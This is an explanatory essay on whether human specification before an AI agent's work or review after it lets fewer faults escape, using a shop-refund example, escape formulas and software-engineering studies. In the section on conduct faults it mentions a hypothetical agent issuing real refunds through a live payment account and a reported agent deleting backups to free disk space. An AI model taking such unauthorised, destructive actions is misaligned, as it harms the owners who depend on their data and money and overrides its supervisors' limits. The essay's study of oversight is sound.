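# Whether human specification before the work or review after it catches more AI agent failures

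## What specification and review are, and how a failure goes undetected

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Agents write software, analyse data and operate other programs, and they make mistakes. The people supervising them can guard against mistakes before the work starts by specifying what they want in written requirements, tests, or formulas that a program can check. They can also review what the agent has made afterwards by reading it, trying it out and judging it.

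Here, a specification is any statement of what the work must do that people make beforehand and can use to judge the work. Upstream work is the human effort before the agent starts: stating requirements, answering questions, and writing or approving tests. Downstream review is the effort people spend judging the product. A supervisor can spend a given hour on only one of them, and engineers disagree about which does more good.

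### The agent and its workflow

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a system with three parts: a language model that plans and reasons, a harness that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it, and a scaffold that gives the model access to tools and services. These parts run in a loop in which the model acts, receives the outcome and adapts, so a single prompt with a single answer does not count. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents in use, also requires that the system can make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user. In practice, this means it can change things on a computer and choose its own tools. So between the request and the result, an agent makes many decisions that no person has looked at.

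Descriptions of the workflow differ mostly in how many steps they divide it into. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a guide for practitioners, lists four phases: specify, plan, implement and validate. Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding agent starts with exploration, in which the agent reads files without changing anything. The agent then drafts a plan, which the user can edit, and starts coding once the user approves it. A GitHub agent takes a written task, plans, writes the code, runs the tests and then asks a person for a review. The full sequence has eight stages.

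| Stage | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Someone asks for a result, often in a sentence or two | Say more, or ask for less at once |
| Clarification | The agent or a colleague asks about gaps | Answer, and raise points nobody asked about |
| Specification | The wishes become requirements, tests or formulas | Write them, or correct a draft |
| Plan | The agent sets out how it will do the work | Edit, approve or reject the plan |
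| Execution | The agent acts, takes in the outcome, acts again | Watch, interrupt, restrict its access |
| Automatic checks | Programs run tests and scan the product | Choose beforehand which checks must pass |
| Review | A person judges the product | Read it, try it, send it back |
| Use | Customers or colleagues rely on the product | Notice failures and report them |

Approving a plan sits on the border. The agent has already done some thinking, but it has built nothing yet.

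*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set permissions and standing instructions in advance, planned jointly with the agent, and reviewed its output. They talked most about review and rarely watched the agent in real time. Before the work, they could not always tell how much detail an agent needed. Afterward, they had to review code that they had not written and understood only superficially, and they had to read everything again each time the agent made a correction.

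Some tools make the final review compulsory. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, a person must approve the agent's changes before they join the shared code, and the developer who asked for the work cannot give that approval. This rule makes the review independent, but it also means that the person who best knows what the request meant cannot approve the result.

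### A refund feature with three faults

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to add refunds, so that customers can return items and get back what they paid for them. The owner has two more rules in mind but doesn't write them down: customers may return items only within 30 days, and the shop keeps the delivery charge when a customer returns only part of an order.

The agent fills both gaps with assumptions. Its code accepts returns at any time and refunds a share of the delivery charge with each item. The code also makes an arithmetic error by rounding each item's share of a set price up to the next cent. Three mugs sold as a set for $10.00 come to $3.34 each, so a customer who returns them one at a time gets $10.02 for the mugs.

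Gaps like the owner's are common. In Piskala's example, a developer asks an agent to add photo sharing to an app but doesn't specify the file formats, the size limits or who may see what. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that in such cases the agent typically starts building on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and adds further demands, and new misunderstandings appear.

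*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, which is a wrong state inside the system that may or may not reach the user. A failure occurs when the service the system delivers departs from correct service. A fault can also lie dormant, producing no error until particular inputs trigger it. For example, a shop with a rounding fault might never discover it if it sold mugs only in sets of four for $10.00, because each mug comes to exactly $2.50.

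Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than against the written description of that function. A product can therefore match its specification and still fail, in which case the fault is in the specification. If the written description were the standard, the shop owner would have no grounds to complain about a refund on day 45.

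In terms adapted to agents, a fault is a flaw in a specification, program or other product that can lead to a failure. A failure is behaviour or a result that departs from what the people concerned wanted. An escaped fault is one that passes every check and is still there when people use the work.

The missing time limit and the repaid delivery charge are intent faults, because the work does what someone wrote or what the agent assumed, but not what the owner wanted. The rounding slip is an implementation fault, because the request was right on this point (customers get back what they paid) and the code does something else.

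A conduct fault is an action the agent takes during the work without permission, whatever the quality of the result. The shop's owner might tell the agent to use a test account, but the agent tests its code by sending real refunds through the live payment account. The finished code would look the same either way. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) includes a real case, described by participants at a June 2026 retreat of senior engineers, in which an agent ran low on disk space and deleted backups to make room. The report of an earlier retreat, *The future of software engineering* (2026), separates specifications, which describe what should change, from constraints, which state what the agent must not touch. A request that describes only the desired result omits the constraints.

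### What a reader of the code could notice

Judging any output requires a standard of what is right, which software testers call an oracle. It can be an expected value, a rule or a person. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues survey where oracles come from. A formal specification can supply one. Some faults, such as crashes, can be recognized without a specification because nearly everyone agrees that they are wrong. Where no automatic oracle will do, the last resort is a person, who relies on informal expectations, norms and knowledge of the field.

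Now give the refund code to a competent programmer who has seen the request but knows neither of the owner's unwritten rules.

The programmer can catch the rounding slip, because arithmetic and the request are enough to show that $10.02 is more than the customer paid for the mugs. A tired reader may still miss it, but only through inattention.

The delivery charge is harder to judge. A line in the code refunds a share of it, so the programmer can see that there is a choice and ask about it. But the programmer cannot tell from the code alone whether the choice is wrong, since a shop might well want to refund delivery.

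No line of the code shows that the time limit is missing. A programmer who has worked in retail may wonder why there is no limit and ask the owner, but nobody could work out from the code that the limit should be 30 days rather than 14 or 60.

Barr and colleagues define the difference exactly. Let *D* be the oracle in use and *G* the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right. Write *D(a)* when the oracle accepts a behaviour *a*. The oracle is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*, meaning everything it accepts is right, and complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*, meaning it accepts everything that is right. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls the two errors a miss, when a program that did something wrong passes, and a false alarm, when a program that behaved properly fails.

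When the programmer accepts a refund on day 45, *D(a)* holds and *G(a)* does not, which is a miss. Reading the code more slowly would not change that. A check's miss rate is the share of faults of a given kind that it fails to find. The same person reading the same code can therefore have a low miss rate for rounding errors and a miss rate close to 100% for violations of unwritten rules.

The time limit can go unnoticed at every other stage too. The agent doesn't ask about it. The plan lists a return button, a calculation and a payment, and the owner approves all three. The automatic checks pass because the agent wrote the tests along with the code, and they cover a mug returned after three days. Wang and colleagues point out that tests from the same source as the code are no longer independent evidence, and that people must now also check whether the tests capture the intent. After the shop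 goes live, a customer returns a mug on day 45 and receives the refund, and no error message appears. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure and note that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, through its consequences. The shop's owner might first notice it in the quarterly accounts.

### Preventing a fault and detecting one

If the agent had asked about time limits and the owner had answered, the fault would probably never have existed. Avižienis and colleagues call this fault prevention. They distinguish it from fault removal, which means checking the product, diagnosing what is wrong and correcting it. Checking should then start again, since a repair can have unwanted effects.

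Asking which side "catches more" fails to distinguish the two. In one version of the shop example, the owner answers questions before the work and states both rules. The agent follows them and makes only the rounding slip, which the reviewer finds, so no fault escapes. In the other version, the owner answers nothing and the agent produces all three faults. The reviewer finds the rounding slip and asks about the delivery charge but overlooks the time limit. Review has now caught two faults instead of one, but the shop is worse off because the time-limit fault escaped.

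Counting catches therefore credits review for faults that a few questions would have prevented, and gives the questions no credit. A fairer measure is the number of faults that get past the checks, which depends on how many enter the work and what share the checks miss. Prevention is still hard to measure, because finding out what a question prevented means running the same request without it and seeing what the agent builds.

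Some of the work done before the agent starts detects faults rather than preventing them. A colleague who reads the owner's draft rules and asks about late returns has found a fault in the specification before any code exists. A test that the owner writes in advance may not stop the agent from rounding badly, but it can expose the error once the test runs.

A specification remains useful after the agent has finished. Avižienis and colleagues observe that testers looking for faults that arose in development generally compare the product with its specification. Once the owner has written down the 30-day limit, the programmer who could not have guessed it can check for it. Specifying the work beforehand can therefore lower the miss rate of review, although the two compete for the same hours. Review can also improve specifications. When a mismatch turns up in Piskala's validation phase, the team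 must either fix the code or revise the specification, and a revised specification can be used for the next piece of work.

### The two positions

The case for putting effort into the specification is that agents generate a lot of code from it, and a flaw in it carries over into all of that code. Participants at the retreat of February 2026 reported moving their attention from the code to the plans and specifications that precede it. Some organisations were already experimenting with spec-driven development, which treats the written specification as the authority and the code as its product.

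The opposing argument is that checking is now the scarce resource. The June retreat's participants held that agents can produce code, specifications and tests far faster than any organisation can come to trust them. People also find out what they want partly by seeing it. Fowler (2026), a software author who helped to convene both retreats, wondered in *Fragments* whether the rise of specifications would bring back "waterfall" development, in which a team fixes all its requirements before it builds anything. Fowler still sees value in building and releasing small pieces often.

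The camps overlap more than this suggests. The checks the June participants favoured include tests that limit what an agent may generate, and people can write those tests before the agent starts. They were also wary of having a person read the code, the most familiar kind of downstream review, and nobody in the room could cite data on how many defects it catches.

Most of the evidence on either side comes from software, because programs are easy to test and the work leaves records. Researchers can test many programs with little effort and get the same verdict each time; Wang and colleagues say tests dominate the benchmarks for coding agents because they are precise and reproducible. GitHub's agent saves its changes as it goes and logs the key steps, so others can trace what happened. An agent that analyses data or designs an interface may also leave a log, but Wang and colleagues find it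 hard to define a general pass-or-fail standard for these tasks. Such work often lacks an easy automatic check that might expose a rounding error, so results from software may overstate how much review can find there.

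## How effort before and after the work changes the number of escaped faults

The number of faults that escape depends on how many enter the work and what share of them each check misses. If 20 faults of one kind enter, the automatic tests miss half, and a reviewer then misses half of the rest, 5 escape. The same multiplication works for every kind of fault, and adding up the kinds gives the total:

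*E* = Σ *N*ₖ × *m*ₖ₁ × *m*ₖ₂ × …

Here *E* is the expected number of escaped faults, *N*ₖ is the number of faults of kind *k* that enter the work, and *m*ₖ₁, *m*ₖ₂ and so on are the miss rates of the checks, in order. Each miss rate is the fraction of the faults reaching a check that the check misses. Intent, implementation and conduct faults need separate terms because a check can do well on one kind and badly on another. For example, a person who reads only the finished refund code will miss nearly every conduct fault.

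Upstream work mainly lowers *N*, but it can also add a check, as when the owner writes a test for late returns. Extra review lowers one of the miss rates. A supervisor can decide where the next hour should go by comparing how much it would lower *E* on each side. An hour of upstream work lowers *E* by the number of faults it prevents times the share of them that the checks would have missed. An hour of review lowers *E* by the number of faults that reach the reviewer times the drop in the reviewer's miss rate. Preventing a fault that the tests would have caught anyway reduces repair work but doesn't lower *E*.

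An hour spent on specification before the work prevents different faults depending on what people specify. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares agents given full task descriptions with agents given descriptions in which some part is missing or vague. When the goal was underspecified, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. Underspecified context mostly increased token use, by an average of 66,600 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). When the constraints were missing, agents finished about as often as with the full description, but every completed run failed the constraint checks.

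*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human review is no longer worth its cost, because as automated reviewers catch more faults, fewer are left for a person to find, while the person's time costs as much as before. The shrinking benefit follows from the formula, but the conclusion holds only for kinds of fault that the automated reviewer can recognize. These don't include breaches of unwritten rules, such as the shop's 30-day limit.

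### Two projects with different faults

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent's work contains 20 intent faults and 30 implementation faults, and review catches 20% of the intent faults and 60% of the implementation faults. Then 16 intent faults and 12 implementation faults escape, 28 in all. If the supervisor has some extra hours, using them on specification would halve the number of intent faults, while using them on review would raise detection to 30% of intent faults and 75% of implementation faults. A second project also has 50 faults, but only 4 are intent faults.

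| Faults introduced | Extra hours go to | Intent faults escaping | Implementation faults escaping | Total escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 intent, 30 implementation | Nothing | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| 20 intent, 30 implementation | Specification | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 20 intent, 30 implementation | Review | 14 | 7.5 | 21.5 |
| 4 intent, 46 implementation | Nothing | 3.2 | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| 4 intent, 46 implementation | Specification | 1.6 | 18.4 | 20 |
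| 4 intent, 46 implementation | Review | 2.8 | 11.5 | 14.3 |

Specification prevents slightly more escaped faults than review in the first project and far fewer in the second. The people are equally skilled in both projects, so the difference comes from the mix of faults. If the extra time is ten hours, specification prevents 0.8 escaped faults an hour in the first project, compared with 0.65 for review. In the second, it prevents 0.16, compared with 0.73 for review.

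Extra specification prevents 0.4 escapes for every intent fault that would have entered the work, because it stops half of these faults and review would have missed 80% of those. Extra review prevents 0.1 escapes per intent fault and 0.15 per implementation fault. The two prevent the same number of escapes when there are twice as many implementation faults as intent faults, so with these rates extra specification prevents more whenever intent faults make up more than a third of the total.

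A supervisor with twice the time could do both. In the first project, that would leave 14.5 faults, a reduction of 13.5. This is slightly less than the sum of the separate reductions, 8 and 6.5, because the extra review has fewer intent faults left to catch.

The example understates the benefit of specification because it assumes that written rules don't help the reviewer. If they raised the detection rate for the remaining intent faults from 20% to 50%, 17 faults would escape with specification alone in the first project, instead of 20. In the second project, 19.4 would escape, still well above the 14.3 that escape with review.

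### Checks that miss the same faults

Multiplying the checks' average miss rates can greatly underestimate how many faults escape. Take two reviewers, again with invented numbers, who each have a 10% chance of missing any fault in the easier half and a 70% chance of missing any fault in the harder half. Each has an average miss rate of 40%, and 0.4 × 0.4 gives 16% of faults getting past both. The correct figure is 25%, the average of 1% for the easier half and 49% for the harder half. This happens even if the reviewers never talk to each other, as long as they find the same faults hard.

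Each further round of the same review catches fewer faults. Out of 100 faults, the first reviewer catches 60. Of the 40 left, 35 are hard to catch, and the second reviewer catches only 15. A third would catch about 8.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general rule. Let *a(i)* be the probability that check A misses fault *i*, and *b(i)* the same for check B. Averaged over the faults that a program is likely to contain, the share that both checks miss is

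mean(*a* × *b*) = mean(*a*) × mean(*b*) + cov(*a*, *b*)

The covariance, cov(*a*, *b*), is positive if faults that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When a team repeats the same check, *b* equals *a* and the covariance becomes the variance of *a*, which is never below zero, so repetition never does better than independence would predict. In the example with two reviewers, the variance is 0.09, which is the difference between 25% and 16%. A second reviewer with the opposite strengths, who missed 70% of the first one's easy faults and 10% of the hard ones, would also miss 40% on average, but only 7% of faults would escape both reviewers.

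Littlewood and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. The experimenters seeded each program with eight faults taken from real signalling work. Of the students whose results counted, 27 read the code and 36 tested the program.

In the second program, readers missed 44.0% of the faults on average, and testers missed 49.3%. If their misses had been independent, one reader and one tester together would have missed 21.7%. They missed only 17.9%, because the two methods had different weaknesses. For example, 94% of testers missed one fault that only 15% of readers missed. Two readers would have missed 25.3%, and two testers 32.9%. In the first program, a reader and a tester together missed 19.9%, close to the 19.4% expected if their misses were independent, but still less than two readers or two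 testers would have missed.

These combined figures had to be calculated because each student used only one method. The experimenters had also chosen faults that either method could find, whereas both would usually miss a breach of an unwritten rule.

The railway data also show the reversal in the invented example. Readers missed 70.4% of the faults involving train route labels, and testers missed 29.2%. On the other faults, readers missed 33.3% and testers 54.6%. Route faults made up a quarter of the total, and reading was the better method overall. Littlewood and colleagues then recalculated for a program in which route faults make up half. Testing was better there, missing 41.9% of faults against 51.9% for reading.

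In that recalculation, two rounds of testing also did slightly better than one round of each method, missing 19.2% of faults against 19.4%. This result is fragile because it assumes that all faults of a type are equally hard to find, which Littlewood and colleagues show makes repeated checks look more effective than they are. For the original mix of faults, the same assumption put the share missed by two readers at 20.7%, while the full data gave 24.4%.

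Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known evidence that people working separately make the same mistakes. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Some had also proposed using a second version as a low-effort check, accepting any output on which the two versions agreed. Both ideas depend on the versions rarely failing together.

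Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether radar echoes came from a threatening object. The students all worked from the same specification and were not to discuss it with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 tests, and then ran on a million random inputs. Even the worst program was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 inputs, judging by the test statistic Knight and Leveson report.

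About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, several students checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary testing may remove the faults peculiar to one programmer and leave the shared ones. If so, someone who reviews code after testing faces a harder set of faults than someone who reviews untested code.

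The experiment covered one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, so the size of the effect may differ for other problems or longer programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found the effect again when AI agents did the same task, although voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures by about two thirds.

### What faults cost when they escape, and when they don't

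The formula counts every escaped fault as one, but some do far more damage than others. In *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Littlewood (2016) recalls data that Ed Adams collected at IBM. Of the faults found in operation, 30% were so rare that each would cause a failure at most once in 5,000 years of use. Finding many of those faults would barely improve reliability.

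The remedy is to weight each kind of fault by the loss it causes. Slides from the USC Center for Software Engineering (2002) use a standard measure, risk exposure, which is the probability of a loss times its size, summed over all sources of loss. Weighting can reverse the ranking in the second invented project, which had only 4 intent faults. Specification prevented 1.6 intent escapes, while review prevented 0.4 intent escapes and 6.9 implementation escapes. If an escaped intent fault does more than 5.75 times as much damage as an escaped implementation fault, specification is the better use of the hours. In the shop, the rounding slip loses two cents on a set of mugs and a late refund loses the full $10. To compare their risk exposure, the owner would also need to know how often each happens.

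Faults that review catches also take time, because someone has to get them repaired and check the result. In the first invented project, the supervisor who spends the extra hours on specification has 20 faults to repair, compared with 28.5 for the one who spends them on review. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had to read everything again after each correction, so 8.5 more repairs could use up a good part of the extra hours.

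*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes tracking this burden with a "verification tax", which is the cost of automated checks, review, security work and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. A high ratio can mean that the agent is producing poor work or that the task is risky and deserves expensive checking. A low ratio may only mean that people are approving changes without reading them. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how many faults escape.

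### Is there a right amount of specification?

In *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Clear Specs*, Markus Eisele, a developer advocate at IBM Research, argues that total effort follows a U-shaped curve as a team specifies more. A team that specifies almost nothing goes through rounds of correction in which a person must judge every output, while one that specifies everything spends a lot of effort at the start. Total effort is lowest in between, he says, around well-structured acceptance criteria (conditions that the finished work must meet) or scenarios in near-plain English that a program can run as tests. Eisele also counts the effort of checking the specification itself before an agent builds from it, which he thinks most accounts leave out.

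The U shape follows if the first few statements of what is wanted prevent a lot of trouble, and each further page prevents less but takes about as much effort to write and check. Both assumptions are plausible. It takes the shop owner seconds to write "returns within 30 days", and by page fifty there may be few surprises left to prevent. But under these assumptions the lowest point could be almost anywhere. A single sentence may be enough for a script that someone will run once. Eisele accepts that the best amount varies, with less detail for exploratory work and more for routine data handling or for agents that pass work to each other, but he gives no measurements of it.

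Some evidence supports the left side of the curve. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cutting a full specification down to a user story, a short statement of what a user wants, raised the agent's costs on all five programming tasks, by between 13% and 115%. A milder cut, which kept the requirements and success criteria, raised costs by about 26% (90% interval −3% to +63%) and changed the share of tasks solved by −1.5 percentage points (interval −7 to +4). Thin specifications thus cost more to run, but it is unclear whether they let more faults through. These figures also exclude human hours, which Eisele's argument is mostly about.

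The support for the right side comes from argument and experience. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) disputes that a specification precise enough to generate a program is simpler than the program. In a later article, *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, Eisele describes teams whose plans reached 1,000 lines. Engineers reviewed the plans, but the code still diverged from them, and someone had to work out from the code what had happened. He now recommends describing only the next change and discarding most of the text once that change ships.

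*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) draws similar cost curves but states that their shape, and even the existence of a best region, are untested hypotheses. The same hours of specification prevented five times as many escaped faults in one invented project as in the other, which gives a reason to doubt that one best amount would suit every team.

Agents can also draft specifications, which reduces the effort needed to make them detailed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a trial at BMW in which practitioners often reported saving a full working day per feature. People still have to check that the draft describes what they want.

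### When code is cheap to regenerate

If an agent can rebuild a program in minutes, correcting a misunderstanding takes much less time, so there is less reason to think everything through first. In *Make All Your Tokens (and Your Brainwork) Count*, AI researcher Andrew Ng says that for a quick prototype he would rather spend 10 minutes on an inferior specification, look at what the agent builds in 20 minutes, and then refine the specification than think about the design for an hour. Many of his early versions had confusing screens, and he doubts that more planning would have revealed this. He still recommends careful design beforehand for large systems, where early decisions are hard to reverse.

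In the formula, the prototype is an early check with a low miss rate for anything a person can see. The shop's owner would probably notice a refunded delivery charge on the screen, but would discover the missing time limit only if they happened to try a late return. Running the agent again may not be cheap either. OpenAI has said that a wrong attempt costs it close to nothing, but Pike objects in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* that this is true only for people who don't pay for their tokens.

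The case for specification can also be stronger when code is easy to regenerate. *Disposable Implementations* (2026) considers teams that replace code instead of maintaining it, with agents building each new version from the team's existing requirements and tests. Suppose someone added a safeguard for retrying failed operations to the old code after an incident. If no requirement or test mentions it, the new version may lack it. Each rebuild can introduce the same fault, and the team has to review the new code every time. The team only has to write a test for the safeguard once, and it works for every later version.

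Rebuilding can also be a way to check the specification. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends having agents build the same thing twice, independently, and treating any difference in behaviour as a sign that the specification is ambiguous. For the refund feature, this might well reveal that the specification doesn't settle what happens to the delivery charge, if one agent refunds it and the other doesn't. But Knight and Leveson's result applies here too. If both agents accept returns at any time, the two versions will behave the same way and comparing them won't reveal the missing time limit.

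## What software projects show about errors in requirements

The two invented projects had the same number of faults but needed different treatment because one had far more intent faults. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out and recording what a system must do, has real figures on how often serious faults begin as intent faults and how well people find them early. All of this evidence comes from human teams, and agents may produce a different mix of faults.

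### Where serious faults begin

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 387 software errors from two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, that testers found late, when the parts of each system were already running together. Lutz classed 209 of them as safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced errors from the flaw in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the team's process that had made the mistake likely.

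The main human cause of the safety-related errors on Voyager and Galileo was that developers had not recognised or understood the requirements, and in nearly half of those cases a requirement was missing. Many of the errors nonetheless looked like bad programming. In about half (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo), the software did something other than what its functional requirements called for. In others, it left out a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data was reasonable, or used a wrong limit. A reviewer who does not trace an error to its cause could therefore record an intent fault as an implementation fault.

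The remaining errors involved exchanges between the software and other components. These came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers, rather than from misunderstandings within a team. Programmers made wrong assumptions about undocumented hardware behaviour. Errors that did not affect safety more often began in the design.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), studied incidents instead of test results. Its booklet *Out of control* (2003) covers failures of control systems, the equipment that runs machinery and industrial processes, and reuses the incident analysis from the 1995 first edition. HSE classified 34 incidents by the stage at which the primary cause arose. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification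 in 44% of incidents, changes after the system entered service in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%.

The 44% is 15 of 34 incidents. A random sample of that size would be compatible with a true share of about 29% to 61%, and HSE did not draw a random sample. The booklet is mainly meant to raise awareness, and it uses cases in which people could have prevented obvious defects.

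The errors Lutz studied had also passed whatever checks the programmers and early testers made, and the faults HSE studied had passed every check before the incident. As an invented example, suppose a project starts with 20 specification faults and 80 coding faults. If the checks remove half of the specification faults and 90% of the coding faults, 10 specification faults and 8 coding faults remain, and the share of specification faults rises from a fifth to more than half.

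The figures are still useful despite this filtering, because a supervisor who wants fewer escaped faults cares about the ones that get past the checks, and HSE's incidents are examples of those. But a large share of specification errors among them can have two explanations. People may specify badly, in which case the remedy could be a better specification. Or they may specify reasonably well while the later checks are poor at finding this kind of fault, in which case the remedy could be a different kind of review.

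Perry and Stieg (1992) got a very different result in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, a survey of the people responsible for change requests on one release of an AT&T system with more than a million lines of code. Only 4.9% of the requests were traced to requirements, compared with 10.6% to design and 18.2% to coding. Requirements therefore made up about 15% of the requests traced to these three stages. Most of the other requests concerned the test equipment, duplicated earlier reports, or came from users who had misunderstood how the system was supposed to work.

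These faults also surfaced mostly in testing, so the filtering alone probably doesn't explain why AT&T's share was so much lower than the spacecraft results suggest. The share was probably also lower because Perry and Stieg counted trivial and serious faults alike, and because the release changed only 15–20% of an existing system, whose purpose people presumably understood by then. The survey has weaknesses too. About a third of the questionnaires never came back, people answered from memory up to nine months after the repair, and problems that the team solved during requirements and design left no record.

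NASA (2013) describes a later internal review in which most of the 130 root causes came from poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not from coding errors. This is consistent with Lutz's findings, although the review doesn't separate requirements from design.

The studies make it likely that errors in requirements cause a large share of the serious faults in systems that are new or closely tied to physical equipment. They don't support a single figure for all software. When a team adds a small feature to an old program, the share may be closer to AT&T's 15%.

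### How much could anyone have specified?

Tracing an incident to a missing requirement is easy in hindsight. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace. The researchers judged that additional code could have averted 40% of them, a group that includes missing requirements and situations nobody had anticipated. In 85% of all the incidents, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping, so there was often no crash to alert anyone.

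Prokop doubts that requirements documents could have covered many of these cases. In 2007, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication because their computer systems crashed at the International Date Line. A requirement about the date line would have prevented this, but somebody would have had to think of it. Prokop suggests that a test under realistic flight conditions might have been a better way to find the problem. The researchers judged that in 16% of the incidents, the team could not reasonably have known beforehand what it needed to know. Such judgments are subjective, as Prokop says, but they set a rough limit on what more specification could have prevented.

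Lutz and Mikulski write in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that teams working on spacecraft and other complicated, highly interactive systems keep discovering requirements after the system has entered use. An hour of upstream work can therefore prevent only the intent faults that somebody could think of in that hour. The shop's owner already had the 30-day limit in mind, but perhaps nobody at the shop knows yet what should happen when a customer returns a gift that someone else paid for.

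### What a late correction costs

The best-known argument for early effort is that a fault in the requirements takes much more time or money to correct the longer it stays. Its main source is a curve that Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, published in *Software Engineering Economics* in 1981. Boehm combined data on large systems at IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and TRW, a defence contractor. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues went back to these sources in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016). For large projects, the curve rises about a hundredfold before the software is delivered. For small projects, Boehm's own data gave a flatter curve. It's hard to tell exactly what the curve measures, because "cost" in the original studies can mean calendar time, working time or money, and the studies didn't publish their data points.

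The software developer Laurent Bossavit has criticised how later writers repeated these figures. Menzies and colleagues give the example of a 2004 NASA report that listed nine sources as studies of what errors cost at each stage. Only Boehm's book used real project data on the cost of corrections. Four of the others were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, and one had no entry in the bibliography. In *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, Hall (2007) prints a similar steeply rising curve without a source and uses it to argue that formal specification saves money.

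The effect may still be real despite the poor citation. Perry and Stieg mention that AT&T's internal cost data agreed with Boehm's. Menzies and colleagues also cite engineers from Toshiba and IBM who reported that on large projects, faults cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on. None of these companies' data is open to inspection. But at one NASA centre, certain non-critical faults took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

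Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their working time in minutes and record for each fault when it arose and when someone removed it. For each removal activity, such as an inspection or a test, the researchers divided the time spent by the number of faults it removed. These are the results for faults that arose in the requirements:

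| Where the team removed the fault | Median minutes per fault | Minutes at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, author's own review | 13 | 42 |
| Requirements, colleagues' inspection | 12 | 40 |
| Design, author's own review | 10 | 34 |
| Design, colleagues' inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code, colleagues' inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Tests of single units | 10 | 40 |
| Tests of combined units | 33 | 95 |
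| Tests of the whole system | 24 | 126 |

Menzies and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these stages, including for faults that arose in design or coding. The only exception in the study was a threefold rise for faults that arose in planning and remained until unit tests.

The values in the last two rows of the table are still two to three times as high as those in the first. Times in system tests varied so much that the study could easily have missed a real increase of that size, but it rules out anything like a hundredfold rise in projects of this kind, which typically had about six people and lasted two months.

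The result may not carry over to other teams. The Team Software Process requires a lot of early inspection, and teams that choose it are probably more disciplined than most. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the process. The researchers also didn't distinguish serious faults from minor ones, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may persist in very large systems or in designs that are hard to change.

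The most important limit for choosing between upstream work and review is that the data end at delivery. A fault was logged only when somebody found it, so the recorded times don't show how many faults the teams never found. Quick late fixes are a reason to worry less about finding a fault in week six instead of week one, but not about missing it altogether.

Adding the 30-day limit to the refund feature might take ten minutes, whether before launch or half a year later. But by then the shop has paid out half a year of refunds it did not want to give. Boehm's curve and the study of 171 projects both concern the work of making the fix. The loss from refunds depends on whether the fault is still there at launch and how long it remains, even if late fixes take no more work than early ones.

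### How well people find faults in a specification

Teams that want to catch requirements faults early often inspect the requirements document. Several people read it separately, then usually meet to combine their lists of faults. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, found general agreement that inspections are effective at finding faults, but were unsure whether the benefits justify the cost.

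How reviewers read makes a difference. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta compared three ways of reading. Some reviewers received only a description of the kinds of fault to look for. Others also had a checklist, with questions such as whether the document defined all interfaces clearly. The third group used "scenarios", step-by-step procedures for finding one class of fault, and each member of a team had a different one. Porter and Votta first ran the experiment with Victor Basili, using 48 graduate students as reviewers, and then repeated it with 18 professional developers.

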